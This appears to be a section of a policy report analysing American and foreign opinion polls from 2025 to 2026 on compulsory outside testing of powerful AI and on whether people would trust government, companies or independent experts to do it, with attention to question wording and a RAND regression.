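Since 2025, universities, commercial pollsters, news organisations and advocacy groups besides Fathom have also asked Americans about outside checks on AI. Some asked whether outsiders should have to check powerful AI, and large majorities said yes. Others asked who should do the checking, and the results vary, mostly because the pollsters offered people different lists of answers to choose from.

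### Should outside checks be compulsory?

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026, starting on the 18th (its two reports give different end dates, the 19th and the 29th). Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, got a less lopsided result when it asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between two schemes for government review of the most advanced models. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% wanted compulsory review and 22% wanted voluntary review.

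Part of the 24-point difference comes from the answer options. Everyone in Verasight's results either supported or opposed the idea, while 14% of the institute's voters weren't sure. Of the institute's voters who chose an option, 75% wanted compulsory review. The rest may come from the polls naming different reviewers, a third party in Verasight's question and the government in the institute's. The institute's voters could also choose a voluntary scheme instead.

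Such a scheme already existed when the institute's survey began, because President Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing eight days earlier. But another question in the survey described officials as still considering an order, so the 65% doesn't measure opinion of the one he signed.

Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slowed development. An Arabic report, Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the share as 86%. Such a requirement wouldn't necessarily involve independent auditors, though, since a company could test its own model against a benchmark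 that outsiders wrote.

A Carnegie Endowment survey from the spring of 2026 has the same ambiguity. Jefferson Public Radio reports that about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, which leaves open who would run the tests. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Vigers and Lall note that the poll didn't cover which rules people had in mind.

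Most of these polls gave people little or no argument against the idea. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, however, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with five arguments for and five against testing AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, before they are used. Its report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, found that a majority considered each opposing argument convincing, but 79% still favoured compulsory tests. A program that screens loan applications differs greatly from a frontier model, so the survey is better evidence that support for testing can survive criticism than of how many people want frontier audits.

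### Polls that offered independent experts

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published its results on 21 October 2026. It showed people a list and asked them to pick the three they most trusted to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these shares:

- Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry: 48%
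- A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- None of those listed: 17%

Experts came first, but respondents had three choices each, so anyone who picked both experts and the agency counts towards both figures. Since 17% trusted nobody on the list, at most 83% picked anything, and the shares for experts and the agency add up to 81%. The two groups may therefore be almost entirely different people, which would mean the public is divided over who should regulate AI. But everyone who picked the agency may also have picked experts, which would mean many people would like the two to do it together.

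Slightly more than half of the respondents didn't choose independent experts, even though they could pick three options. The question was also about regulating AI, which normally includes making rules and punishing those who break them. Experts outside the government can't do either without legal powers.

Gallup's question is closer to auditing. Its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project asked who should carry out safety tests and evaluations before a company releases an AI system. Among respondents, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to 157%. The shares for experts and the government add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have wanted both to do the testing.

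### Polls that didn't

The AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether AI companies should write their own safety standards and judge whether they are meeting them, or whether the federal government should do both. Respondents preferred the government by 62% to 24%. They could not choose to have the government write the standards and a private auditor check compliance.

During the June dispute in which the administration restricted Anthropic's models, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe. Most respondents (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. When Verasight asked more generally who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and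 35% weren't sure.

In a December 2025 poll reported by Fox News, 61% of voters chose some part of government to oversee AI (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). The tech industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, only because the poll split government into three options.

The AI Policy Institute tested how much the alternatives matter by asking the same voters twice about banning new data centres in their community, with the ban worded identically. The ban won with 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but lost with 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails. Similarly, we can infer little from a poll in which the government beats the companies about how it would do against independent experts.

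### RAND's survey of 2,000 adults

The most detailed academic study of the subject is the survey by Sargent and colleagues at RAND. They questioned 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through the American Life Panel, a standing group of survey participants, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and income.

Respondents first rated how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems and have a responsible body oversee them. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options appeared in random order, and each person could pick only one:

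- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

Sargent and colleagues count the first six answers as organisational forms, although one of them, "no oversight", is not an organisation. The most popular answer was "none of the above". More than half of the remaining responses went to the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

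The researchers treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. Some people probably did use it that way, since the list had no "don't know" option. But it could equally mean that respondents distrusted everyone on the list or wanted someone who wasn't on it. The question about monitoring had just mentioned a nonprofit organisation as a possible overseer, but the list that followed didn't include one. Respondents who would have trusted a nonprofit or a university had no other answer that fit.

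The survey didn't ask people to explain their choices. Instead, the researchers used multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic goes with each choice while holding the others constant. In simplified form, the model is

ln(Pₖ / P₀) = aₖ + bₖx + …

Here Pₖ is the probability of choosing option k, P₀ is the probability of choosing "none of the above", and x is a rating the respondent gave earlier. Each extra point on the rating multiplies the odds of choosing k over "none of the above" by e raised to the power bₖ. When k is a multinational partnership and x is the rated importance of monitoring, bₖ is 0.208, so each extra point raises the odds by 23%. The table shows the multipliers for three of the ratings, with a dash where the link wasn't statistically significant.

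| Option | Importance of monitoring AI | Importance of US leadership in AI | Concern about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | – |
| Public-private partnership | – | 1.28 | – |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| No oversight | 0.73 | 1.31 | – |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | – |

Compared with an otherwise identical person who rates monitoring at 5, someone who rates it at 10 has almost three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 40% lower odds of choosing private firms. Sargent and colleagues suggest that people who care about monitoring expect private firms to provide less effective or less legitimate oversight. This is plausible, but the regression shows only that the two views are correlated.

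People who worried about China were more likely to choose American institutions, public or private. The multinational option still did well, even though RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of the sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher. People in households earning $50,000 or more were more likely than the poorest to choose either partnership, and men had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing a public-private partnership or private firms over "none of the above".

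The study has a serious limitation as evidence about auditors because it asked about organisations that manage and operate an AI system, which are the ones an auditor would check. The researchers chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and some proposals do combine operating AI with overseeing it. But someone could want a public-private partnership to run the most powerful models and a government inspector to check the partnership.

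Navigator's results suggest that wording matters a great deal. In its poll, 21% chose an international organisation, with the United Nations given as the example, even though people could choose three candidates. That was well behind a new federal agency. In RAND's survey, by contrast, a multinational partnership did better than the US government. People may respond better to "partnership" than to "the United Nations", and to "a new federal agency" than to "the US government".

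### Rule-maker, tester or enforcer

The table puts the main questions side by side.

| Poll | Job | Independent experts on the list? | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Test AI before release | Yes | Experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Make rules | Not among the published answers | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company 16% |
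| RAND, 2025 (Sargent and colleagues) | Manage and operate AI | No | "None of the above" first, then the two partnerships |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Oversee AI | Not among the main answers | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Set standards and check them | No | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Judge whether a model is safe | No | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
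| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say in a dispute | No | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI (pick three) | Yes | Experts 48%, new agency 33%, companies 21%, international body 21% |

Independent experts come first in both questions that offered them as an option. The government comes first in most of the other questions, counting the three branches in the Fox News poll together.

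Gallup's figures only weakly support the conclusion that people want the government to make the rules and experts to run the tests. The government got 54% as a rule-maker and 48% as a tester, so its support hardly depended on the role. It fell from first place to second mainly because the question about testing included a more popular option. To find out whether the role matters, a pollster would have to offer the same list of options for both roles.

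Enforcement may be an exception. In Verasight's survey, 80% would give the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Since 89% supported review by an independent third party, many respondents must have wanted both. The two answers are consistent if outsiders find the danger and the government acts on it. But Verasight didn't ask whether anyone else should have the power to block a release, and it's hard to think who else could.

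### What counts as a government audit?

The Maryland survey seems to offer the best evidence of public support for government inspectors. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers mandatory government pre-tests and government audits, and reports that 78% favoured giving the government authority to audit AI programs already in use.

The questionnaire shows that respondents approved something broader. The proposal would allow the government to audit the programs itself "or to contract independent third parties to audit them". The tests before use would be run by the government or by an independent third party "verified by the ...". An IVO would fit that last description quite well. The 78% and 79% therefore include people who would like government inspectors, people who would like private auditors and people who don't mind, in unknown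 proportions.

Under the audit proposal, the government would hire the outside auditor, but under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would. Supporters of licensed auditors therefore can't assume that the 78% would accept the Act's arrangement as readily.

Most respondents also accepted arguments for distrusting both government and companies. The most convincing argument against compulsory tests, which 69% accepted, was that federal bureaucrats would have excessive power and could build their own bias into the tests. That is a reason to keep officials at a distance. But 84% accepted an argument that companies are often reckless in pursuit of profit and cut corners on safety testing, which is a reason to worry about any auditor who depends on them for business.

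The Program for Public Consultation asked again in *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The report combines a national survey of 2,509 adults in February with surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts from 27 May to 25 June. Nationally, 74% supported government audits and 78% supported a "government-designed" test, which leaves open who would run it.

The same surveys asked about a new federal agency to monitor AI, define best practices, recommend policy and enforce regulation. Nationally, 80% supported it, and support ranged from 75% to 83% across the battlegrounds. In Navigator's poll, only 33% put a new federal agency among the three institutions they trust most. These results are compatible, because respondents to the other surveys were asked about the agency on its own.

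### Trust changes with the president

In February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A smaller share, 59%, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fathom's respondents also trusted technology companies more than federal agencies. Yet when the AI Policy Institute and Verasight asked people to choose between the government and the companies, far more chose the government. People may think that a company shouldn't judge its own product, even if they expect little of the government.

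Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Its figures in this table cover people who lean towards a party as well as those who belong to it.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 74% | 61% |
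| Support a new federal AI agency, February 2026 (Program for Public Consultation) | 85% | 79% |
| Support testing by government experts, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 56% | 65% |
| Prefer government-led standards to company-led ones, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 67% | 61% |

Between the two surveys, distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The change of president is the most likely explanation, as it is for the similar reversal in Fathom's surveys. Distrust of companies changed less, rising by 6 points among Democrats and falling by 7 among Republicans.

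Support for particular policies is much less partisan. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans wanted compulsory third-party review, and that 53% and 52% wanted the government to have the final say. Most people in both parties also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026.

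Democrats in particular seem to want a stronger government role while doubting that the present government would perform it well. This might explain why they were keener than Republicans on a new agency but less keen on testing by government experts, which the AI Policy Institute described as something the federal government was already doing. But the nine-point gap on testing is close to the margin of error for groups of about 350 people, so it could be chance.

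RAND's regression doesn't include respondents' political party. Respondents took the survey two months into Trump's second term, and some Democrats may have avoided choosing the US government because he was running it. The same survey in 2024 might have produced a different ranking.

### Other countries

British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. In Britain, an independent regulator is usually a public body that ministers don't directly control. It therefore combines the independence of outside experts with the powers of government, which American pollsters tend to offer as separate options. The result doesn't show whether the British would want the regulator to employ its own inspectors or to license private ones.

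Trust in government also varies too much between countries to assume that American results apply elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A government inspectorate in Singapore would probably start with more public confidence than one in the United States.

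### Licensed auditors against government inspectors

None of these polls, American or foreign, asked people to choose between a government-licensed outside auditor and a government inspector, and there may be no poll that has. The closest questions are Gallup's, in which experts were preferred to the government as testers by 24 points, and Navigator's, in which experts were preferred to a new agency by 15.

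Both results make it likely that a licensed auditor would poll well if the pollster described it as a group of independent experts. Like Fathom's surveys, they don't show that it would still poll well if respondents knew that the AI company chooses and pays the auditor.

The polls provide even less evidence on whether a government licence would make people trust an auditor more or less. Verasight's survey shows that linking a plan to a politician can change answers. Verasight asked respondents about a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told half of them that the plan was Senator Bernie Sanders's. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Mentioning that the Trump administration would license the auditors might have a similar effect on Democrats.

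A direct comparison wouldn't be expensive. A pollster could describe a single job, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and randomly vary who does it. One group would read about government scientists, and another about a private firm that the government licenses and the developer hires. A third could read about a licensed firm that the government assigns and pays from a common fund, which would show whether people object to private auditors or to the way companies choose them. With about 800 people in each group, a seven-point difference between any two would usually be detectable.

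The pollster should let people say they don't know. More than half of Verasight's respondents said they didn't know when asked about a dispute in the news at the time, and far fewer people have probably heard of an independent verification organisation.
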